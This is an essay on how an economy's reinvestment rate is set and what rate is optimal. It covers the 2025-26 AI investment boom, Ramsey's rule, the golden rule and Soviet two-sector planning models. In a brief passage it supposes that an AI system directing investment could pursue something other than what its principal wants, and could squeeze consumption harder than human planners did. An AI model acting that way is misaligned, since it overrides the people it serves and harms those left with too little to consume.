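# Who sets the reinvestment rate when machines run the economy

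## What is the reinvestment rate, and who sets it today?

The reinvestment rate of an economy is the share of its output that goes into building and replacing capital goods. The rest goes to private or public consumption. Capital goods are things people make to produce other things, such as machine tools, power stations, chips and robots. Consumer goods are the goods and services people use for their own sake, such as food, housing and medical care. A country that makes more capital goods this year usually has fewer consumer goods now and more later.

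In most countries nobody picks the rate, but in the Soviet Union and other planned economies a small group of officials did, and they often gave priority to capital goods. Their experience is relevant to the future because AI systems and robots may come to do nearly all the work and make most investment decisions. Someone or something would then still have to decide how much output goes to people and how much is reinvested in more machines.

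### A small numerical economy

Suppose an economy has 300 units of capital, which produce 100 units of output a year. Each year 5% of the capital wears out, and replacing it takes 15 units of output. If people consume 75 units, 25 are left for investment, of which 15 replace worn-out capital and 10 add to the stock. The gross reinvestment rate, which includes replacement, is 25%, and the net rate, which excludes it, is 10%. The economy starts the next year with 310 units of capital and, if the new machines are as productive as the old ones, produces 103.3 units of output.

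Here is what happens if people divide the same 100 units differently:

| Consumption | Gross investment | Change in capital | Gross rate | Net rate | Output next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | −10 | 5% | −10% | 96.7 |
| 85 | 15 | 0 | 15% | 0% | 100.0 |
| 75 | 25 | +10 | 25% | 10% | 103.3 |
| 65 | 35 | +20 | 35% | 20% | 106.7 |

An economy that consumes 95 units still invests something, so its gross reinvestment rate is positive. But it invests too little to replace the machines that wear out, so its net rate is negative and its output falls.

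In the table, the growth rate of output equals the gross rate divided by the capital needed per unit of yearly output (here 3), minus the share of capital that wears out each year. At a gross rate of 25%, that is 0.25 ÷ 3 − 0.05, or about 3.3% a year. Under this rule, an economy that keeps a 35% gross rate consumes less than one at 25% for five years, and more from the sixth year on. Whether the early loss is worthwhile depends on how one weighs consumption now against consumption later, which is a matter for the theory of the best rate.

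The arithmetic overstates the gains from investment because it assumes the 320th machine is as useful as the 300th. With a fixed number of workers it generally isn't, because eventually nobody is free to run it.

How long machines last also matters. If the 10 new units of capital wear out at 5% a year, half a unit more must be replaced each year. If they are computer chips that lose a quarter of their value every year, the increase is 2.5 units. So an economy that moves into short-lived capital can raise its gross rate with little or no rise in its net rate. The split is physical as well as financial. A bakery cannot make turbines, so a country that wants to invest much more must first expand the plants that make capital goods, or buy the machines abroad.

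### How a market economy arrives at a rate

In the third quarter of 2026, consumer spending was 67.6% of US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces, according to Marketplace's *Has the U.S. economy always been this reliant on consumer spending?* (2026). Gross private investment was 17.7% of GDP in 2025, down from 18.6% in 2022, according to *Shares of gross domestic product*, a FRED series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes from official data. Government purchases are larger than the remaining share because GDP subtracts imports. The 17.7% excludes public investment, such as roads and schools. It is also a gross figure, and a good part of it only replaces worn-out capital.

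Nobody chose the 17.7% figure. The resources for investment come from firms, which keep back part of their profits, and households, which save part of their incomes. Governments add to these savings when they run surpluses and draw on them when they run deficits. In the small economy, firms might keep back 17 units and households save 10, while the government runs a deficit of 2, leaving 25 units for investment. If foreigners lend the country another 4 units, it can import 4 more than it exports and invest 29 without consuming any less this year, but it will owe the lenders part of its later output.

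Interest rates connect all these decisions. If firms want to invest 30 units and savers supply only 25, borrowers bid up interest rates. Some firms then drop their projects, some households may save a little more, and some foreign money comes in, until the supply of funds matches the demand. Banks can also lend before anyone has saved the money. If workers and machines are idle, the extra spending can raise output, so investment grows without anyone having to consume less. But when the economy is already busy, the spending pushes up prices, and the central bank usually responds by raising interest rates.

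Governments can influence the reinvestment rate through taxes, borrowing and the central bank, and they can do more in wartime. US consumer spending fell below half of GDP in 1944, when the government rationed goods and urged people to save, according to Marketplace. But much of what consumers gave up went to the war, so a low consumption share doesn't prove that the reinvestment rate is high. Consumption can also be low without government intervention. The historian Louis Hyman told Marketplace that businesses were the big spenders in the late 1800s, investing heavily in railroads while ordinary workers earned too little to buy much.

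### The AI building boom of 2025 and 2026

A few firms can change what a country invests in, even if they don't set the overall rate. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which includes the AI company xAI, are set to spend as much as $828 billion on data centres, chips and other capital in 2026, with Amazon alone spending $220 billion. The first four will spend nearly three times what they spent in 2024, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs estimate AI investment at about $600 billion for the year, some 2% of GDP, according to *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (Axios, 2026). Their figure is presumably lower because company budgets also cover buildings abroad and capital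 that has little to do with AI, such as warehouses.

Big technology companies used to pay for their investment out of their own cash. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in the third quarter of 2026, four of the five (all but Microsoft) spent more on capital than their operations brought in, and some are turning to lenders and investors for the difference. Those companies now compete with families who want mortgages for the same pool of savings.

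Despite all this, the national rate hardly changed through 2025. Gross private investment was 17.6% of GDP at the end of 2024 and 17.5% a year later, on FRED's quarterly figures. FRED's data also show a shift in the mix, with business equipment rising from 5.0% to 5.4% of GDP over that year and business structures slipping from 3.0% to 2.7% between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026. The overall share may well have risen since. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports first official estimates that business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% in the third quarter of 2026, against 3.4% for GDP as a whole.

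The economist Paul Krugman argues in *AI Versus Everything Else* (2026) that the AI boom is taking resources from nearly everything else, mainly by raising interest rates. An economy close to full employment has little spare saving, so firms that suddenly want much more of it have to outbid other borrowers, and rates rise for everyone. Higher rates barely slow AI companies, because interest is a small part of the cost of owning equipment that loses value fast. A chip that loses a quarter of its value each year costs its owner about 30% of its price a year when interest is 5%, and 31% when interest is 6%. For a building that loses 2% a year, the same rise takes the cost from 7% to 8%, an increase of a seventh. So the builders of houses, offices and factories cut back instead.

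Krugman's evidence is that technology investment has climbed as a share of GDP since the start of 2023 while all other investment has fallen. During the 1990s technology boom, by contrast, other investment rose too. He argues that this was mostly because large inflows of foreign money paid for the boom.

The two shares moved in opposite directions, but this doesn't prove that one caused the other to change, and other economists read the episode differently. The Goldman Sachs team found that crowding out is real but smaller than one might expect, and that part of it falls on other technology investment. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, agrees with Krugman about the crowding out but thinks interest rates are the lesser cause. Baker says data centres take construction workers and chips directly, and other builders can't find staff. Baker also doubts the common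 view that AI explains most of the past year's rise in long-term interest rates, which was about one percentage point. Investors may instead expect the Federal Reserve to keep its own rate higher.

The timing gives Baker some support. Housing construction fell in six of the seven quarters to September 2026, but most of the past year's rise in mortgage rates came in the two months before Baker wrote, at the end of October. That rise cannot explain the early part of the fall. AI may not explain it either, since deportations had also reduced the building workforce.

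Much of the new equipment is imported. GDP counts only what a country makes at home, so when a firm buys an imported server for $1 million, the accounts add $1 million to investment and subtract $1 million as imports. The economist Menzie Chinn, in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), finds that computer and software investment added about as much to growth in the third quarter of 2026 as imports of computers and chips took away. This comparison leaves out the construction of data centres. Precise figures are hard to come by because the national accounts have no separate line for AI, as Federal Reserve economists point out in a paper covered in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

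A country that imports machines can add capital without cutting its own consumption this year, because people abroad are doing the saving. Krugman, contrasting today with the 1990s, sees no sign of a surge of foreign investment. That is a little hard to reconcile with Baker's report that the third-quarter trade deficit was close to its record, since a country that buys more from the world than it sells has to borrow or sell assets to cover most of the difference.

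There is little evidence so far that the boom has made consumer goods more expensive. Krugman mentions scarce electricity, and soaring memory-chip prices that hurt makers of cars and personal computers, but gives no price figures for either. Baker provides the most solid figure, that prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter after falling for decades. But Baker presents it as a fact about business investment, and it is weak evidence about household bills. Consumer prices overall rose at a rate of only 2.1%, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis release *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Consumer spending grew at a rate of 3.8% on the first estimate.

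Part of that growth came from the boom itself. Chinn's *An AI Boom Reversal* (Econbrowser, 2026) cites Bigot and Espic's estimate that higher share prices account for about half of the growth in US consumption in 2025. People who live on wages gained much less. Baker estimates that the total wage bill rose just 0.6% after inflation over the year to the third quarter of 2026.

The squeeze has so far reduced other construction more than consumer spending. Some of that still affects consumers, because the construction includes new homes, which the national accounts count as investment. A country can hold its reinvestment rate at 17.5% while it builds fewer homes and more data centres. Judging whether investment serves people therefore requires looking at what the country builds as well as at the rate.

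Private investors can also get this wrong. Krugman points out that the tax code subsidises data centres, and that Meta spent $80 billion on the "metaverse", a virtual world it has since largely given up.

### Automated work and automated decisions

Company boards and executives decided on the investment behind the AI boom, and human crews are doing the construction. The idea that machines run the economy combines two changes: machines replace labour, and AI systems decide where investment goes. Either could happen without the other. Robots could do all the work in factories while the human owners still decided each year how much to pay out and how much to spend on more robots. Or an AI system could allocate a bank's loans, or a ministry's building budget, in a country where people still did the building, nursing and driving.

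Automation could let a high reinvestment rate keep raising output for much longer. In the small economy, the 320th machine was of little use without somebody to run it, but that limit disappears if robots run the machines and build more robots. Automation would also change who receives the income. Most people now get their share of output through wages, and their savings from those wages help set the rate. If nearly all income went to the owners of machines, the rate would depend on what those owners wanted.

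Automating investment decisions raises a separate problem of whose aims the investment serves. A planner here is whoever divides output and directs investment, whether an office, a ruler or an AI system. The principal is the person or body the planner is supposed to act for. A market economy has many investors and no single planner. AI systems might leave it that way, with thousands of them investing for thousands of separate owners, or they might concentrate the decisions in very few hands. In either case, a system could pursue something other than what its principal wants, even in an economy where people still did all the work.

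Planned economies are informative because they had identifiable planners. Historians can't find a file in Washington on why Americans invested 17.7% of GDP in 2025. But Soviet leaders argued about investment, set targets and left papers behind, so historians can compare what the leaders wanted with what they ordered and what people got to eat.

The comparison is weak in one large respect because the workers were human and had to eat in order to work. If planners squeezed consumption too hard, workers could slow down, strike or rebel. Even a planner who cared only about steel had a reason to feed steelworkers. Robots need electricity and spare parts, but nobody has to feed them or keep them content. A planner in a machine economy could therefore push reinvestment further than Soviet planners did, and for longer, before production suffered.

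## What rate would serve people best?

Economists still work out the best reinvestment rate with a method the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey published in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). Ramsey imagined a nation that lasts forever, with a constant population and no wars or earthquakes to destroy what it builds. People gain well-being from consumption, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. Ramsey also assumed a ceiling on the well-being that wealth can provide, which he called bliss. Saving more brings the nation near bliss sooner but leaves it less to consume in the meantime.

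The economist John Maynard Keynes showed Ramsey a quick way to find the balance. Suppose a family saves £300 a year. If it saves £1 less this year, it reaches every later stage of its progress 1/300 of a year late. That costs it 1/300 of the gap between bliss and its present yearly well-being. In return it gets to spend £1. At the best rate the cost equals the gain, so:

saving × well-being from an extra £1 = bliss − present well-being

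In Ramsey's example, a family earns £500 a year, and bliss is 8 units of well-being a year. If the family spends £200, it gets 3 units, which is 5 short of bliss, and spending another £1 would add about a sixtieth of a unit. Multiplying the remaining £300 by 1/60 also gives 5, so the family should save £300, or 60% of its income. Ramsey conceded that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

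### The Ramsey rule

Keynes's shortcut fails if later well-being counts for less than present well-being, so Ramsey solved that case separately. The modern version of his solution needs two value judgements. The discount rate, ρ, is how much less a unit of well-being counts for each year of delay. The elasticity of marginal utility, η, is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. A person who consumes twice as much as another gets half as much well-being from an extra unit of consumption if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

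Now suppose people consume one unit less this year and invest it at a net return r, which is what capital yields in a year after paying for its own replacement. Next year they can consume 1 + r units more. Each of those units is worth less, by ρ because it comes a year later and by ηg because people are richer by then, where g is the growth rate of consumption. If r is greater than ρ + ηg, the swap raises total well-being and people should invest more. If r is smaller, they should invest less. Under the best plan no such swap helps, which gives the Ramsey rule:

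r = ρ + ηg, or g = (r − ρ)/η

The rule fixes how fast consumption should grow but not where it should start. The economist Partha Dasgupta, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), finds the starting point for an economy where r stays the same however much capital people build. Net output is then r times the capital stock, and if people reinvest a share s of it, capital grows at the rate sr. Capital has to grow as fast as consumption. If it grew more slowly it would eventually run out, and if it grew faster people would be building machines whose output nobody ever consumed. So sr = g, and the best net reinvestment rate is:

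s = g/r = (r − ρ)/(ηr)

This rate is a share of net output, which excludes the output used to replace worn-out capital. When the small economy adds 10 units of capital, its net output is 85, so its rate on this measure is about 12%.

### Half of all output

A machine economy might come close to a constant r, since a shortage of workers wouldn't hold it back. Its r could also be very high. One estimate is 0.59 a year, based on how fast today's US industries could reproduce their own equipment without human labour. That is also the economy's Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest balanced growth it can sustain if it reinvests everything. At that rate, the economy would double about every 14 months. The table applies the formula to an economy that starts with 100 units of net output a year, with growth compounding continuously.

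| η | ρ | Growth rate of consumption | Net reinvestment rate | Consumption at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 58% | 98% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 29% | 49% | 50.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 33% | 55% | 44.6 |

Raising η from 1 to 2 shifts half of all output from machines to people. Engineers can't determine which value is right, because choosing η means judging how much a gain to the rich is worth compared with a gain to the poor.

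Even at these growth rates, people on the 98% plan consume less than people on the 49% plan for almost 12 years. If they were used to consuming 75 units, they need six and a half years to get back to that level. Taken literally, the plan would starve them first, since nobody can live on 1.7% of an output like today's.

A planner can avoid that by setting a minimum. If people need 30 units to live decently, the planner sets those aside and reinvests 98% of the remaining 70. People then start with about 31 units, and the overall reinvestment rate drops to 69%, though it climbs back towards 98% as the economy outgrows the minimum.

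The formula can also be written as s = (1 − ρ/r)/η. As Ramsey noticed, the discount rate matters only relative to the return, so it has little effect when r is high. Dasgupta calculates the best rate at a return of 5%, using the values from William Cline's, William Nordhaus's and Nicholas Stern's studies of climate change. The last column here repeats the calculation for a return of 59%.

| Economist | η | ρ | Best rate at r = 5% | Best rate at r = 59% |
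|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 1.5 | 0 | 67% | 67% |
| Nordhaus | 1 | 3% | 40% | 95% |
| Stern | 1 | 0.1% | 98% | 99.8% |

At a 5% return, Nordhaus and Stern are 58 percentage points apart on the reinvestment rate, entirely because they discount the future at different rates (ρ). At a 59% return, they nearly agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says discounting has caused more argument than any other part of Ramsey's theory, but in a fast-growing machine economy the choice of η would usually matter far more.

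Dasgupta calls the 98% figure outlandish, especially because the formula gives it however poor the economy is. The figure follows from treating a 1% loss of consumption as equally bad for everyone. If a poor generation gives up half its consumption and this doubles a later generation's consumption, the loss and the gain cancel out in the formula when η = 1.

### The golden rule

Past economies had a limited number of workers to run their machines, so they didn't have constant returns. In 1961, the economist Edmund Phelps asked which reinvestment rate gives such an economy the highest consumption it can sustain permanently. His answer, according to the 2006 Nobel Prize committee's account of the work, is a rate equal to capital's share of income. He called it the golden rule because each generation reinvests at the rate it would want other generations to choose.

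Capital's share has historically been roughly a third. Suppose that holds in the small economy, so that 1% more capital raises output by about a third of 1%, and 5% of capital still wears out each year. Here is where the economy settles if it keeps to one gross reinvestment rate:

| Gross reinvestment rate | Output in the long run | Consumption in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100 | 85 |
| 25% | 129 | 97 |
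| 33% | 149 | 99 |
| 45% | 173 | 95 |
| 60% | 200 | 80 |

An economy that reinvests 60% of its output produces twice as much as one that reinvests 15%, but its people consume less because 120 of the 200 units it produces each year go to replacing worn-out machines. More capital stops raising consumption when an extra unit produces only enough to cover its own wear. At that point, capital's total income equals the total spent on replacement. In an economy that isn't growing, replacement is the only investment, so capital's share of output equals the reinvestment rate. A growing economy is reinvesting too much if the net return on capital has fallen below the growth rate of output.

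Phelps showed in 1965 that reinvesting more than the golden-rule rate is bad for every generation, however much or little one values the future. If the economy that reinvests 60% of its output cuts that share to one third, consumption jumps from 80 units to 133, then falls gradually towards 99 as the surplus machines wear out, staying above its old level throughout.

Raising the rate toward the golden rule from below is different because consumption has to fall first. If the 15% economy raises its rate to a third, consumption falls from 85 to 67 and stays below its old level for about 21 years. The golden rule is therefore an upper limit on sensible reinvestment, not a target, and anyone who discounts the future should stop short of it. The small economy should settle at a gross rate of 28% if ρ is 1%, and 21% if ρ is 3%. η doesn't affect these long-run rates because consumption has stopped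 growing by then.

Phelps's ceiling was of the same order as the US saving rate of the time, the Nobel Prize committee notes, so it didn't call for a big change in policy. Automation would raise the ceiling to 80% if machines took over enough work to bring capital's share to 80%, and it would approach 100% if they did everything. In an ordinary economy, critics of a planner who reinvests 60% of output can show that everyone would gain from a lower rate. In a machine economy with a ceiling above 60%, that argument would fail, and critics would have to show instead that the planner gives too little weight to the people alive now.

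### When waiting always pays

The Ramsey formula gives no sensible answer for some values. With r = 0.59, η = 0.5 and ρ = 0.01, it gives a reinvestment rate of 197%. This is because delaying any consumption plan by a year makes it a third better. People consume nothing for that year while the whole capital stock grows by a factor of 1.80, and then they carry out the same plan at 1.80 times the scale. When η is 0.5, consuming 1.80 times as much gives 1.34 times the well-being, or 1.33 times after a 1% discount for the delay.

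But the delayed plan can be improved in the same way, and so can the one after that. There is no best plan, because every plan is worse than a later version of itself. A planner who keeps improving the plan never lets anybody consume anything, which is the worst possible outcome.

Waiting makes the well-being from consumption grow at a rate of (1 − η)r a year, and discounting reduces that rate by ρ. Endless postponement is therefore a problem whenever η is below 1 and ρ is below (1 − η)r. If η is 1 or more, no later consumption can make up for a year without any. If η is 0.5 and the return is 5%, a discount rate above 2.5% prevents endless postponement. With the same η and a return of 59%, the discount rate would have to be above 29.5%, which hardly anyone would defend on ethical grounds.

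Limits on land, minerals or energy would end the postponement. *Limited factors and why optimal growth has led to destruction* (2025) studies an economy with constant returns and limited resources. It finds that a very patient planner puts investment ahead of consumption until capital reaches the maximum the resources allow. After that, the planner holds consumption steady and people get the benefits.

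### Should later people count for less?

Ramsey thought ρ should be zero. He wrote that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". The economist Arthur Pigou had made a similar complaint in 1920, which the HET Website's *Optimal Growth* quotes. Pigou thought people see future pleasures as smaller than they are because "our telescopic faculty is defective", and so divide their resources over time according to an irrational preference.

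Ramsey was less strict in private. Some time before the 1928 paper, he discounted the future in an after-dinner talk to the Apostles, a Cambridge society. One explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) attribute to the economist Ken-Ichi Akao, is that the talk was about Ramsey's personal discount rate and the paper about the public one. A person can consistently care more about this year than the next century and still think a government shouldn't.

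Even someone who gives all generations equal weight can discount for the risk that future generations never exist. If there is a 10% chance each year that humanity dies out, well-being next year counts for about 10% less. This risk is one way to justify the ρ of 0.1 in the worked example. With η at 1, that ρ lowers the best reinvestment rate from 98% to 83%. A war that destroys machines but spares people instead lowers the return on investment. Ramsey considered such losses the theory's most serious omission.

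In *On the Concept of Optimal Economic Growth* (1965), the economist Tjalling Koopmans doubted that ethics alone could settle the discount rate, ρ. He argued that the problem is so unfamiliar that people should find out what a principle leads to before they commit to it. So he tried positive, zero and negative discount rates in a simple growth model, and found that zero was the smallest rate for which a best plan exists.

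That result is a problem if the population keeps growing, because the rate in Koopmans's model applies to average well-being. If the population grows 1% a year and everyone counts equally, each year's average should get 1% more weight than the last, which amounts to a discount rate of −1%. No best plan exists at that rate. Koopmans concluded that an endless future puts mathematical limits on "the autonomy of ethical thought".

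A puzzle attributed to the mathematician David Gale, which Dasgupta retells, shows how treating generations equally can go wrong even without growth. A finite cake that never goes stale has to feed infinitely many generations. Dividing it equally would be fairest, but each generation's share would be zero. Any other division could be improved by spreading the cake more thinly.

Koopmans and Peter Diamond also proved that any single-number score for endless streams of well-being must give some generations less weight than others if it meets two conditions. The score must rise when one generation gains and none loses, and it must change only slightly when the stream changes slightly.

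These proofs are a weak defence of impatience. They show that treating all generations equally can leave a planner with no best plan when the future never ends, but not that people living now matter more. The discount rate they require can also be tiny. With η at 1, a rate of 0.1% a year is enough for a best plan to exist in the automated economy, and that plan reinvests 99.8% of net output. Anyone who finds this absurd needs a higher η, a guaranteed minimum or a serious risk of disaster to justify reinvesting less.

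### What experts think ρ and η are

In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) surveyed economists who had published on long-term discounting, and about 180 gave figures. For ρ, the most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5%, the mean was 1.1%, and the highest answer was 8%. About 38% chose a value between zero and 0.1%. For η, the median and the most common answer were both 1, the mean was 1.35, and answers ranged from 0 to 5.

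An automated economy with a return of 59% should reinvest 73% of its net output at the survey's mean values and 99% at its median values. People would get about a quarter of net output in the first case and a hundredth in the second, so a planner could find respectable opinion in the survey to support almost any high rate.

The economists agreed much more about the overall social discount rate, which governments use to compare costs and benefits in different years. More than three-quarters found 2% acceptable. *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and Freeman, 2023) found that philosophers strongly supported the same figure, for different ethical reasons. The sample included only 29 philosophers, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*.

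Agreement on 2% tells a planner little about a machine economy. In the simple Ramsey rule the social discount rate is ρ + ηg, and the economists expected consumption per person to grow by an average of 1.7% a year. Imagine two experts who both arrive at 2% in this way, one with η = 0.5 and ρ = 1.15%, the other with η = 1.18 and ρ = 0. They would give the same advice about a railway. In an automated economy with a return of 59%, the first expert's values lead to endless postponement, and the second's to a reinvestment rate of 85%. (Most of the real respondents didn't follow the simple rule, so their views are harder still to carry over.)

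Observing behaviour might narrow the range for η. Drupp and colleagues cite a British estimate of between 1.5 and 2, which would put the best rate between 49% and 66% if ρ is 1%. But they point out that η can stand for several things, such as a wish for steady consumption over one's own life, dislike of inequality between people, or dislike of risk. A person might hold different views on each.

Inequality is probably the most relevant of these to a machine economy, because later consumers would be so much richer. Suppose a government can take one unit from someone who consumes ten times as much as a poor person. With η = 1, the transfer is worthwhile if more than a tenth of the unit reaches the poor person. With η = 2, it is worthwhile if more than a hundredth does. People who accept the second figure for taxes should, to be consistent, be reluctant to make poorer people today consume less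 so that richer people can consume more later.

### What people save and what they would vote for

One way to avoid choosing ρ and η is to let people decide how much to save. Koopmans attributes this view to a school that includes the economist Peter Bauer. The school holds that the right balance between generations is the one that people's own saving decisions imply.

The economists Amartya Sen and Stephen Marglin argued in the early 1960s that private saving can differ from what the same people want collectively. Suppose a country has 1,000 citizens, and each cares about a stranger's consumption, present or future, 1% as much as about their own. Investing one unit gives people in the future two units. A citizen who invests alone loses 1 unit of satisfaction and gains only 0.02, so nobody invests alone. If a law makes all 1,000 invest, each citizen loses 1 directly and about 10 through sympathy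 with the other 999. But people in the future gain 2,000 units, which each citizen values at 20. Every citizen would vote for the law because that gain exceeds their total loss of about 11.

The argument depends on how much people care about living strangers. If citizens valued the consumption of living strangers at more than about 1.9% of their own, and that of future strangers still at 1%, they would vote against saving more. People might well feel that way if they expected their descendants to be far richer. Private saving can therefore differ from what people would choose collectively, but without knowing how much they care about living and future strangers, nobody can tell how large the difference is, or even be sure that people would vote to save more.

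Phelps and Robert Pollak found a related problem in 1968. Suppose parents care equally about the consumption of their children and grandchildren, but more about their own. Their children will also care most about their own consumption, so they will save less for the grandchildren than the parents would have liked. Each generation might therefore gain from a rule that made all of them save more, although none would want to be the only one bound by it. The rule is only worth having if later generations keep it. Ramsey's calculation likewise assumes that no later generation will selfishly consume what earlier ones have saved.

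Private saving also gives patient people a growing share of the economy. Ramsey showed that if families live for ever and differ in their discount rates, the thrifty end up in bliss and everyone else sinks to subsistence. Long before that, the thrifty families would largely determine the national saving rate, because they would do most of the saving. Ramsey also remarked that a socialist state would use an interest rate to make the best use of its existing capital, but couldn't work out directly from that rate what share of income to save.

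Models of AI-driven growth can easily leave out who chooses the reinvestment rate. *GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, simulates how investment in computing leads to automation, which then funds more investment. It finds the path of investment by assuming a benevolent social planner who maximises the discounted consumption of one representative consumer. Epoch AI says it did this to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets will be organised. Users can make the planner uncertain about AI progress, or have it overlook some of the benefits of research, but the planner still acts for the consumer.

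GATE's results show what a well-meaning planner would do under the chosen values. They are forecasts only if whoever controls investment has the same aim. Because the model has a single consumer, its results are the same whether everyone shares in consumption or the owners of the machines get almost all of it.

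## Why did planners think machines should come before consumer goods?

Ramsey's method treats output as a single good that people can either consume or invest. Planners had to work with actual factories, which can't switch between making consumer goods and making machines. The Soviet engineer Grigory Feldman in 1928 and the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis in 1953 independently built much the same growth model around this fact. The model contains the best economic argument planners had for putting machines first. A country that starts by building machines that make more machines will have fewer consumer goods for some years, but eventually more than if it had started with consumer goods.

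### The Feldman-Mahalanobis model

The economy has two sectors, one that makes consumer goods and one that makes machines. A new machine can go to either sector, but once installed it stays there. The planner controls only λ, the share of new machines that goes to the machine-making sector.

Suppose the economy produces 80 units of consumer goods and 20 units of machines a year, and each unit of capital yields 0.3 units of output a year in either sector. Machines never wear out, and there are always enough workers to run them.

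If λ is 0.2, the machine-making sector gets 4 of the 20 new machines, which raise its output by 1.2, to 21.2. The other 16 raise consumption by 4.8, to 84.8. Both sectors grow by 6% every year, so consumption after t years is 80 × 1.06^t.

If λ is 0.6, 12 of the new machines go to machine-making, whose output now grows by 18% a year. Only 8 go to consumer goods, so consumption creeps up to 82.4. But the yearly additions to consumption also grow by 18% a year, and adding them up gives 66.7 + 13.3 × 1.18^t. For any λ above zero, the formula is:

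consumption = 80 + 20 × (1 − λ)/λ × [(1 + 0.3λ)^t − 1]

| λ | Consumption in year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Overtakes λ = 0.2 in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 107 | 143 | 257 | 459 | – |
| 0.6 | 97 | 136 | 432 | 1,978 | year 12 |
| 0.9 | 85 | 102 | 343 | 2,968 | year 18 |
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | never |

By the time the 0.6 plan overtakes, people have given up 84 units of consumption in all, a little more than a year's worth at the start. They make up the loss by year 16. If each unit of capital yielded 1.0 a year, as it might with fast machines, the 0.6 plan would overtake in year 5 and make up the loss in year 6.

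Consumption never falls under any of these plans. The sacrifice is slower consumption growth, which is easier to impose than a cut. The reinvestment rate starts at 20% whatever the planner chooses, because the existing factories can't switch, and then moves towards λ. Under the 0.6 plan it reaches 56% by year 20. A government that came to power that year and wanted to favour consumers would inherit a huge number of plants that can only make machines. It would have to redirect those machines to consumer-goods factories and wait for production there to grow.

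### Always another reason to wait

The best λ depends on how far ahead the planner looks. A planner who wants the most consumption in a single future year would pick 0.2 from the table if that year is ten years away, 0.6 if it is twenty, and 0.9 if it is thirty. If the thirty-year planner chooses again every year, the target year moves one year later each time, and the planner keeps postponing the shift towards consumers.

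Suppose a planner intends to set λ at 0.2 but considers first sending every new machine to the machine-making sector for one year. Consumption stays at 80 that year instead of rising to 84.8, but machine output rises from 20 to 26. From the fifth year on, people consume more than they would have without the delay, and by the ninth they have recovered everything they gave up, so the delay looks worthwhile. A year later, another year's delay looks just as worthwhile, because people would again be ahead in the fifth year, counting from then, and recover their losses by the ninth. The same is true every year. If the planner delays each time, after ten years the economy makes 276 units of machines a year and still only 80 units of consumer goods.

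In Ramsey's theory, a high enough η or ρ ends this postponement of consumption. The two-sector model has neither parameter, so its users have to supply a value judgement or a deadline themselves.

### What Feldman actually recommended

Feldman, who worked at the Soviet planning agency Gosplan, wrote *National Income and Its Growth* (1928) to find out how much the mass of the people could consume. He accepted that the machine-making sector might grow for its own sake, but "only if it is temporary" and leads to faster growth of consumption later.

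Feldman found that when an economy's two sectors grow at the same rate, that rate equals the yield of capital times the share of capital in the machine-making sector. With a yield of 0.485, an economy that keeps a sixth of its capital in that sector grows by 8.1% a year, and one that keeps a third there grows by 16.2%. Growth can never exceed the yield, which is this economy's Von Neumann growth rate. He thought a country gained little by letting its machine-making sector become more than twice the size of its consumer sector.

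Expanding the machine-making sector was also the last of his three recommendations. He first wanted consumer-goods factories to use their existing equipment better, mainly by working more shifts, and then wanted machine factories to do the same. He compared how much extra capital each method would need to raise growth from about 8% to 16%. Better use of consumer-goods factories would need 1.6% of what that sector already had, for additional stocks of materials. Better use of machine factories would need 4%, and expanding the machine-making sector would need 30%.

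The comparison makes extra shifts look better than they are, because adding a second shift raises a factory's output only once, while a larger machine-making sector raises growth year after year. Feldman knew there was a limit but thought it was far away. In *Growth Rates of National Income, II*, also from 1928, he calculated that the yield of Soviet capital had risen from 0.53 to 0.69 in three years, and he thought 1.5 was possible. That was very optimistic, since much of the rise came from restarting idle factories after the civil war. Feldman also noted that the American figure had shown no tendency to grow.

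He assumed labour would be plentiful. He wrote that millions of Soviet peasants had only equipment like work gloves and shovels, so capital was the bottleneck. The assumption would have failed once industry had absorbed those peasants.

Feldman also tested the official First Five-Year Plan in *The Analytical Method of Constructing Perspective Plans* (1929). He found that the plan would raise accumulation (the planners' word for output turned into new capital) from 24 roubles per 100 roubles of consumption to 44 in a single year and then to 72. This would raise the net reinvestment rate from 19% to 42%. He preferred a version that relied on better use of capital and left people more to consume. He thought one statistician could calculate a complete alternative plan in two or three days, so planners should prepare a series and let politicians choose.

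According to Nicolas Spulber's *Efficiency and the Rate of Growth* (1964), Gosplan's staff set targets for electricity, steel and machine tools "intuitively", then worked out what other industries would have to supply. Only then did they calculate how national income would divide between accumulation and consumption, so the reinvestment rate was a by-product of these targets. The targets kept rising. A draft from August 1928 had heavy industry growing by 142% over five years and light industry by 110%. By December the figures were 221% and 130%.

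So Feldman's model can't explain why Soviet leaders chose as they did. Spulber's *Strategies of Economic Development* (1964) describes other motives. The leaders were isolated among hostile powers and wanted an arms industry. They also wanted independence from foreign suppliers, and Stalin's group saw industrialisation as a way to strengthen its hold on the country.

### Taking the resources from peasants

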